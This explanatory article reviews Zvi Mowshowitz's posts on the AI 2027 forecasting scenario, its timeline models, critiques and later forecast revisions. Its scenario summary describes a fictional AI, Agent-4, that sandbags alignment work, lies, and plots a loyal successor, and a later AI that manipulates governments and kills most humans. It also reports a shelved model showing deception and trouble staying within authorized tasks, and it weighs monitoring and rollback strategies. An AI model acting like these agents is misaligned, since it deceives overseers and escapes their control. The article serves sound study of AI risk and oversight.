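# Zvi Mowshowitz's Commentary on the AI 2027 Scenario

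## What is AI 2027, and what did Zvi write about it?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of the near future of artificial intelligence, on 3 April 2025. In its dated story, a leading American company automates its own AI research during 2027, the resulting systems surpass every human expert, and humanity either loses control of them or narrowly keeps it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as Zvi, responded with two posts that April and a third in June, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025).

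Five people signed the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though this put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. In 2021 he wrote a shorter forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated US chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen is a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student at the time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the others' drafts to make them readable.

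Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, and Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these lift the scenario above a "cool story". Lifland has since been more modest about the timelines and takeoff forecasts. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said that they came late and mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the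 milestones, but the story's dates were not the output of a model, which matters when assessing criticism of the model.

### The story

AI 2027 uses a fictional market leader, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm, and places its American rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Agent-1, in use inside the company by early 2026, codes well but needs careful management. Agent-2, in January 2027, is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running.

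China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and in mid-2026 it begins to pool its researchers around one company, the fictional DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepCent stays no more than a few months behind OpenBrain for the rest of the year, and fear of losing that small lead shapes most of what the Americans do next.

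In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets an AI reason in a dense internal code instead of written English. The other is a more efficient way to learn from the results of long, intensive problem-solving. These breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

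By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning it lacks the goals its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but reliably rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. Agent-4 therefore comes to value success and AI progress, and treats OpenBrain's written rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, which still monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover that the task gives no reason for.

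The evidence is circumstantial. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders. The story forks when the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Within months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser across the US government. It pushes for a military and industrial build-up, increasingly staffed by robots, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. In 2029, the two sides' AIs negotiate a peace deal that replaces them both with a successor they design together. The humans believe this successor will look after both countries, but it inherits the goals of the misaligned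 AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is again 6–4, but for caution. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, and questions isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a less capable model that has to reason in readable English. The President transfers most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain to protect the American lead. The alignment work succeeds, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Most people end up prosperous, but a very small group controls the AIs and the United States dominates a new world government.

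Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either ending. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote the second one partly to work out what success would require, and partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They had tried to write a version with a longer pause but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

### The milestones, and what "2027" means

AI 2027 measures progress by a few thresholds. A *superhuman coder* (SC) is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) threshold is reached, roughly, when a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff* refers to both the period from automated coding to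 superintelligence and how fast it passes; in the scenario it lasts about a year. Later forecasts by the same team also use the *automated coder* (AC), a somewhat weaker milestone than the SC, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.

Two further measures link these thresholds to dates. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The evaluation group METR had reported that time horizons were growing exponentially, and part of the timelines forecast extends that trend.

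The other is the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to these improvements and the rest to more computing power, so Agent-3's multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

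| Date in the scenario | System | Level reached | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Strong on short, well-specified coding tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Near the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman AI researcher | about 50 |

In November 2025, the authors added a note to the website to correct the impression, given by the title, that they expected all this in 2027. That year was their *mode*, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought the event 50% likely, were "somewhat longer". The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remainder to later years or never. The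 mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

Kokotajlo's forecast was the closest to the scenario. According to Lifland on AXRP, Kokotajlo's median matched its timeline when drafting began in early 2024 but had moved somewhat later by publication, while the rest of the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. Zvi wrote in June 2025 that Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. That is hard to reconcile with Lifland's account, and Lifland, who worked on the scenario, is probably the better source. In the launch interview, Alexander gave only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. AI 2027 also says that AI's progress within 2027, from research engineer to better than humans at everything, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario depicts.

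### Zvi's interest in the project

Before writing about AI, Zvi played *Magic: The Gathering* competitively, gambled professionally and traded equities, a career he discussed in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. He was also a prominent writer on Covid. He follows AI news closely on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and cross-posts to LessWrong, a discussion forum used by many people who worry about AI risk.

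Zvi had supported AI 2027 before he reviewed it. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he advised on which charities should receive grants, and he ranked this project first in the entire round. He wrote that he would do so again. He also read the website before publication and sent some minor notes, and he played the wargame version of the scenario. He disclosed all of this near the top of his first post.

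The praise is largely for the scenario's detail. Plenty of people predict human-level AI in a particular year, but a reader can do little with such a date except accept it or not. A month-by-month account with supporting research lets readers find the exact step where they stop agreeing and think about what follows from that. Lifland described the authors' hopes in much the same way, saying they wanted to give other people somewhere to start.

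Zvi's other reason was that the scenario is a baseline. He argued that strange things happen in it even though it assumes only that existing trends continue, with no special surprise: "The future doesn't default to normality." This fits the first half of the story better than the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight trend lines. From 2027 they bend the lines upwards to allow for AIs speeding up AI research, a process they call much less predictable. Much of the disagreement is over whether that feedback is a continuing trend or a new assumption. Lifland thinks the scenario may include too few wild events, since always choosing the most likely next step makes a story calmer than real history.

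### The three posts

The first post, "AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander", annotates *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that Dwarkesh Patel released on the day the scenario launched. Patel, who came in sceptical, had questioned the two men for eight hours and cut the recording to about three. Zvi works through it by timestamp. His main bullet points report what the speakers said and the notes beneath them give his own view, so it is easy to misquote him by attributing to him a claim that is Kokotajlo's. Because he follows the interview, he comments only on what Patel asked about, and where he adds no note it is hard to know whether he agreed or just had nothing to say.

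"AI 2027: Responses" followed the next day, in April 2025. The post contains other people's reactions, beginning with Kevin Roose's coverage in the *New York Times*, and Zvi's replies to them.

Zvi's third post, published on 24 June, responds to an essay from five days earlier. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by titotal (2025), a physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, criticizes in detail the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Zvi goes through the objections one at a time, accepting some and rejecting others, and says more about his own expectations than he had in April.

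None of the three posts fully sets out Zvi's disagreements with AI 2027. In April he wrote that he lacked the "bandwidth" to cover them all and might devote a later post to them, but the June post addressed titotal's objections instead. Readers who want his view of a particular assumption have to gather it from remarks he made while responding to other people.

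## Did Zvi believe the dates?

Zvi thought the scenario's dates were possible but probably too early. In June 2025 he called 2027 "a totally plausible time" for a superhuman coder (SC) to arrive, but said his own median "would be substantially longer". He did not name a year. Most of what he wrote about the dates concerns the calculation behind them.

### How the model turns a trend into a date

The timelines supplement uses two methods to forecast when the leading company will have a superhuman coder (SC) for its own use. Two forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated each quantity in the model, and the code runs many simulations with values scattered around those estimates to produce a spread of dates.

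The simpler method, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's trend. It starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and it stops when the horizon is long enough for an SC. Among the forecasters, Jurkovic set that threshold at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland, who allowed more for the limitations of METR's tests, set it at ten years.

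The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% to an exponential, in which every doubling takes the same time, and roughly 40% to a superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and n doublings together take

10D(1 − 0.9^n) months.

If D is 4 months, to take an illustrative value, going from a horizon of 1 hour to one of 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) requires 7.4 doublings, which take about 30 months on the exponential and about 22 on the superexponential. The gap between the two curves grows with the number of doublings. From the model's actual starting point, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. Lifland's stricter threshold adds more than two years on the exponential but less than eight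 months on the superexponential.

The forecasters preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which starts later. They first estimate when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, a point they call saturation. The model then extends the time horizon again, but only until AIs can reliably complete well-specified coding projects that take people a few weeks. Real work at an AI company is larger and messier, so the model adds an estimated delay for each remaining gap, such as coping with much bigger codebases. The forecasters' central estimates are about 18 months for the time-horizon step and about 24 more for the gaps, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

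That speed-up is a second source of superexponential growth besides the 10% rule, and Zvi wrote that the distinction had confused him at first. As a simulation gets closer to an SC, AIs do more of the research, and each day of real time brings more than a day's progress. The model applies this speed-up to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. The 10% rule instead represents longer tasks becoming easier to extend, so that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks is easier than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

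Zvi accepted both mechanisms. On the second, he argued that somebody who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has already overcome most of the difficulties of sustaining it for ten. The remaining obstacles for people are ageing and changing priorities, which do not affect an AI, and accumulating errors matter less if the system can recover from them. titotal was sceptical because there are many tutorials for short tasks and few for long ones, which should matter a lot for systems that learn from examples.

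Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, later made a stronger argument. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it to bend at horizons of hours or days, as it would have to do to produce an SC in 2027. Lifland had acknowledged in June that the argument was much stronger at long horizons. He also said that without the upward bend, the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower, though still above 10%.

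### titotal's objections and Zvi's verdicts

Under the 10% rule, the total time can never exceed 10D, however many doublings remain, because 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. With the model's D of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal reported that a Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which should push an SC into the distant future. The extra doublings add more than 13 years on the exponential but only about 15 months on the superexponential, so the most likely date for an SC stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

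Zvi agreed that the test had found a real fault, and said that looking for stupid outputs is a great way to fix a model. But he thought the fault mattered little to the forecast. AI that can handle only tasks of a few seconds cannot speed up research much, so the superexponential effects should not begin until horizons reach at least minutes. The forecasters always started at 15 minutes, so they never used the model where it fails. This is a fair defence of the starting point but not of the 10D limit, which makes the distance to an SC matter too little even when the simulation starts at 15 minutes.

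One criticism was that the model left out uncertainty by fixing the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes and the reduction at exactly 10%, although the second number strongly affects the answer. Zvi fully conceded this criticism. He said that nearly all the parameters should be uncertain, and that most other timeline predictions have the same problem. He added that more uncertainty makes both much faster and much slower progress more likely. By then, Lifland had released an updated model in which the 10% figure varies.

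titotal ran the model's curves backwards and found that they matched METR's historical data badly, with the real measurements near the edge of the model's range. Zvi called this "suspicious" but mostly defended the model, arguing that the superexponential curves describe something that hasn't happened yet, so nobody should expect them to match earlier years. Lifland and Kokotajlo's December reply attributed the poor fit largely to a bug in the code, rather than to the design choice Zvi had defended. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential fitted it worse. They admitted to some luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

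The same bug affected the estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers. The forecasters set the present progress multiplier at about 1.1, but running their equation backwards gave a multiplier well below 1 for 2022, when it should have been about 1. That implied research had become 66% faster since then, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. titotal calculated that if the equation were adjusted to match a 10% speed-up, an SC would make research only 1.17 times as fast, which would remove most of the feedback loop.

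Zvi called the objection "technically correct" and said that the model needed reworking. He could imagine AI helping very little until it crosses a threshold of usefulness and then helping a lot, but the equation did not work that way. He also concluded that people should be more sceptical about how much AI speeds up research on the way to an SC, about how near an SC is, or both. Lifland had not examined this objection closely when he first replied in June. A later fix for the bug moved the median date for an SC back by about nine months.

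The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicts saturation between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the code never uses this curve and that the forecasters typed in their own ranges instead. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal said the curve had been thrown in the trash. Zvi disagreed, arguing that a forecaster can reasonably look at a calculation and then adjust it, but he said the supplement should have made this clear and thought Jurkovic's range was unreasonably early. Lifland defended the use of judgement, promised to correct the website, and agreed that the model could plausibly do without RE-Bench.

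Zvi also conceded several smaller points. The forecasters had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which supported faster growth. titotal showed that the shorter delays imply slower underlying progress, because they make the trend in released models steeper than the underlying trend. Zvi agreed, and Lifland dropped the argument. Zvi also agreed that the estimated gaps were mostly guesswork, and that very different curves fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. He thought this last point justified wide uncertainty, which still left plenty of room for an SC in 2028 or 2029.

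Zvi was more worried than titotal about one discrepancy. The two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of about 80, yet they gave exactly the same figure for the lower threshold in the second method. titotal found this odd but didn't pursue it, while Zvi wanted to know how both answers could make sense together. He also wanted Lifland to check, as a top priority, whether the model should combine the two sources of superexponential growth.

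Overall, he thought the criticisms affected "only the price", meaning the timing. If he were building a model, he would keep something like the first method, widen the uncertainty, let the superexponential effects vary in size and starting point, and leave the gaps out of the final calculation. The basic picture would stay the same. AI was beginning to speed up AI research, the benefits would grow sharply once people could leave it unsupervised, and past some point further gains in reliability would get easier.

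According to the December reply, fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few the team found itself, moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Zvi was right that 2027 remained a serious possibility. But the view he defended does not depend on any particular curve, so criticism of the curves could not have weakened it much.

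### How the forecasts have moved since

Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, supports his account. Zvi had written that the move came after publication. The larger shift to later dates did come after publication.

By the autumn, Zvi's timelines had lengthened too. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described them as "modestly longer", though he was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser milestone than an SC. He cut his estimate of the chance of AGI in 2025 by a factor of ten or more and lowered his estimates for 2026 and 2027, but his estimate for AGI by 2030 barely changed. Much of the probability he had given to very early dates depended on a surprise, such as another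 advance as big as reasoning models, and several months had passed with progress only roughly on trend. The gold-medal scores of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad did not impress him much, because one of the two problems that are usually very hard was easier that year and none of the systems solved the other.

During 2025, the scenario's authors also moved their dates later, closer to those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more cautious from the start. FutureSearch had contributed its own estimates to the timelines supplement, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder (SC). FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) explains that its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, although several events had resembled the scenario more closely than they expected, they moved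 their estimate only to 2031.

| Forecast as of | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | SC | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | FutureSearch | SC | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | end of 2028 |
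| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | SAR | during 2027 |

The milestones in the table differ in difficulty. An AC is easier to reach than an SC, and an SAR is harder than either. FutureSearch plots the authors' 2026 dates as forecasts for an SC, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the same dates for an AC. The forecasts therefore moved more from early to late 2026 than the years alone suggest, because the later ones put a harder milestone at an earlier date.

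The April revision came mostly from METR's trend. New models had kept up the faster growth seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. Earlier, titotal had warned that the recent speed-up might be a temporary bump in a slower long-term trend, and Zvi had replied that this assumed there was a fixed trend to return to. Another year of data supports Zvi's view, although it fits a faster exponential as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

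In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of its pace. At that rate, the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in an erroneous graph the scenario's authors had circulated.

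By August the estimate was 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) calculated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace. They counted the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because they had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging its AI projects or giving top priority to acquiring computing power. Their estimates of China's share of that power and of how far it trailed the American leaders were more accurate. They were grading their own predictions, and the results depend on the method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% instead of about 65%.

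The August update made a less explicit concession to titotal by no longer giving most weight to time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon an AC would need and disagreement about superexponential growth could change the answer enormously. The update's preferred measure was now coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and put an AC at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Lifland also revisited his old SC forecast. The model had given December 2028, but he had chosen 2030, and in August he thought the later date looked more accurate. Zvi's instinct in June 2025 had also been to keep the model and expect things to take longer.

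Three months later the authors' forecasts moved sharply earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Extending the recent trend in AIs' judgement about which experiments to run gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Among the simulations in their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

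There is reason for caution about these numbers. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. The team wrote the new post quickly and could not determine why the model had been wrong. If an SAR arrives in 2027, that will not vindicate the original calculation, because its early date owed much to a bug.

Zvi reacted more calmly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that he had made only minor updates in response to METR's findings because "I had already made major ones." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thought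 the authors had moved in the right direction, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

Mowshowitz still expects later dates than the authors do, as he did in June 2025, but the gap is much smaller. His own expectations have also moved a long way. These forecasts normally put a superhuman coder before a superhuman AI researcher, so anyone who gives nearly even odds to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should give at least the same odds to a superhuman coder by then. That is hard to reconcile with a median "substantially longer" than 2027, and in the late 2025 interview his expectations were even further from 2027.

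## Did he accept the fast takeoff and the two endings?

Zvi accepted the fast takeoff more readily than the dates, and in a few places he thought the scenario was too cautious about it. He called the race ending's account of misalignment a good example of how things could fail, but thought the slowdown ending depended on luck.

### How fast research could go

In the launch interview, Kokotajlo guessed how soon AI would have reached its 2025 level if superhuman coders had existed in 2017. He thought algorithms would have improved about 5 times as fast, but AI as a whole only about 2.5 times as fast, because the coders would not have added computing power. Eight years of progress would therefore have taken a little over three. He guessed that superhuman AI researchers would make algorithms improve 25 times as fast. These figures are rough and differ somewhat from the scenario's own.

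If algorithms and computing power each supply half of normal progress, and only algorithmic progress becomes five times as fast, the overall pace is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 times normal, close to Kokotajlo's guess. If algorithms improve 25 times as fast, the overall pace is 13 times normal, and a year's progress takes about four weeks. So takeoff can be fast without any speed-up in the supply of chips, provided that AI researchers can make algorithms improve 25 times as fast, which Patel doubted.

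He thought computing power for experiments would hold them back. The core research teams at leading companies are small, which he took as a sign that extra minds add little. One Napoleon may be worth 40,000 soldiers, he said, but ten are not worth 400,000. Kokotajlo replied that the forecast already assumes steeply diminishing returns to more minds, and that most of the gain comes from thinking faster and choosing better experiments. Zvi found this convincing and called broad scepticism "a rather bizarre position to take". He argued that a company's best people will get far more done if each can manage an army of fast, capable agents. That answers the Napoleon point well, but it is weaker on computing power, since the agents would still be competing for the same chips.

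Patel also asked how anyone would organise millions of AI copies, even if they all shared the right goals, given that human institutions such as the joint-stock company took a very long time to develop. Kokotajlo answered that AIs could go through a year's worth of trial and error in a week. Zvi thought this conceded too much. Organisations are hard to run because their members have different aims and don't trust one another, and Patel's premise had removed both problems. At worst, the AIs could copy human bureaucracies. Zvi expected very similar AIs to coordinate much better than people from the start. His argument depends on Patel's premise, though, and a company that could not verify its AIs' goals would have to slow them down with checks.

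Patel argued that much technology comes from real-world tinkering rather than planned research. Zvi replied that an AI better than humans at everything would also be better at tinkering, and that people would carry out its suggestions. The disagreement over robots was mostly about degree. Patel guessed that a self-sufficient robot economy would take ten years, and Kokotajlo said this meant their underlying models were similar. Zvi was "very bullish on the robots" once superintelligence exists, even if the robots arrive more slowly than in the scenario.

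Patel's last objection was that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual intelligence. Alexander largely accepted this premise and argued that AIs could accumulate culture much faster. Zvi rejected the premise as "intelligence denialism". He argued that people relied on culture because they were not smart enough, and did not live long enough, to work things out for themselves. He offered no evidence for this, and Alexander's reply is safer because it holds even if Patel is right about human history.

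Zvi's more general complaint was that the scenario's AIs mostly use human methods, only faster, when they could probably invent better ones. He also thought companies that focused on teaching AIs to judge which experiments are worth running could succeed sooner than they do in the scenario, although he wasn't sure they should.

### Electricity and construction

Some readers of Zvi's April posts objected that the scenario runs into physical limits. The scenario assumes that AI companies buy up existing and planned electricity capacity. One reader argued that most planned grid expansion already has a customer, and that companies cannot quickly get transformers, turbines or permits, however much they spend. Others replied that an industry with so much money could outbid almost anyone, buy out other firms' contracts, or build its own off-grid power plants. The first reader answered that private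 plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but still need permits, equipment and cooling, and could not add more than 100 gigawatts by 2027.

Outbidding other firms only moves existing power around, so the objection is strong against the scenario's industrial boom, in which factories make millions of robots a month from 2028. It matters less for the 2027 takeoff, which comes mainly from better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Alexander expected an arms race to push governments to create special economic zones without the usual regulations, and conceded that progress would be slower without an arms race. Zvi answered that letting the AIs work would be so economically valuable that if one country held back, another would go ahead unless they coordinated. This explains why governments would want to remove legal obstacles, but turbines would still take time to build.

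### What METR found in November 2026

This debate had little direct evidence for 18 months, until METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The doubled pace METR reported applies to well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. He also notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. He adds that outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

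Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Since algorithms are only one source of progress, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

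In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers what this means for takeoff. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly on Patel's question of whether labour can substitute for computing power. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps. But the finding does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

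This is probably the right reading. In the scenario, Agent-3 multiplies the pace of AI research by 4 in March 2027 and Agent-4 multiplies it by 50 by September. METR's evidence comes from the very bottom of that range. It shows that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, but not that the process will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. The current speedup surprised the AI 2027 team but not Mowshowitz, who was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck.

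### The decision over Agent-4

The scenario's two endings differ in how OpenBrain responds to the evidence against Agent-4. In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without changing the goals behind them and teach the model what to hide. In the slowdown ending, it rolls back to a weaker model that reasons in readable English. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what actually determines the model's behaviour. If it does, monitors can catch a bad plan while the model is still forming it.

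Zvi expected companies to choose the patch. For years he has written a series of posts about alarming AI behaviour that people mostly shrugged off, though they would once have called it unacceptable. He thought it "quite likely this could happen again when it counts."

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is partial evidence against him. A leading company gave up a major launch because of alignment tests rather than ignoring the results. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) describes the model as able to do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of increased deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

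But a company can withhold a release and keep developing its models. OpenBrain's committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 for research inside the company, which has little to do with customers. OpenAI's decision did concern customers, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi reported in *AI #195*. He had made the same distinction before the cancellation, in an August 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He said that delaying releases might not slow the leading companies at all, and that it widens the gap between what they use and what the public can see. He would rather limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

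Warning thresholds can also be easy to cross. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Zvi supports rolling back a seriously misaligned model to an earlier version. He defended this in the August interview, while admitting that it teaches later models to hide misbehaviour, but he doubted that one rollback would be enough. He wrote in April 2025 that the slowdown ending depends on "some rather fortunate assumptions", and in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) he compared it to a "hail mary pass", which Kokotajlo and colleagues let succeed to show that success was possible in theory. For the ending to happen, the company must notice the problem in time,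 have a few months to spare, and solve alignment in those months. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not present it as a plan, so Zvi's criticism is mainly a warning to readers who find the ending reassuring.

### Alignment by default

The endings would matter much less if ordinary training produced AI with acceptable goals (alignment by default). In the launch interview, Alexander put the chance of doom at about 20%, partly because he had not ruled this out. Kokotajlo's figure was about 70%. Zvi gave no number for doom in his reply, but he was close to certain that alignment by default would not happen and said Alexander was "basically on the hopium". Someone can reject alignment by default and still hope that deliberate work will succeed, so Zvi's view can't be compared directly with the two estimates of doom.

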